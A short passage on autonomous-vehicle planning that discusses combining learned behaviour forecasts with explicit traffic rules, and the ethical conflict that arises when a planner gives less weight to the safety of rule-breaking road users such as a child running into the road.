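Cheng and colleagues propose a similar division, in which learned forecasts predict what people will probably do and explicit rules limit the danger from rare behaviour. Their example is a rule that forbids drivers from pretending to let another car merge and then speeding up to hit it. Drivers will plausibly follow such a rule because they have strong reasons to, but a small child may not know the rules at all.

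Reachable sets can also affect how much weight a planner gives someone's safety. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses sets of legal behaviour to identify people who break traffic rules, then gives less weight to the risk they face. The paper also argues that motorised road users have a special responsibility to protect pedestrians, because pedestrians bring much less danger into traffic. These two principles conflict when a child runs into the road illegally, and the designer has to decide in advance how much weight to give the child's safety.
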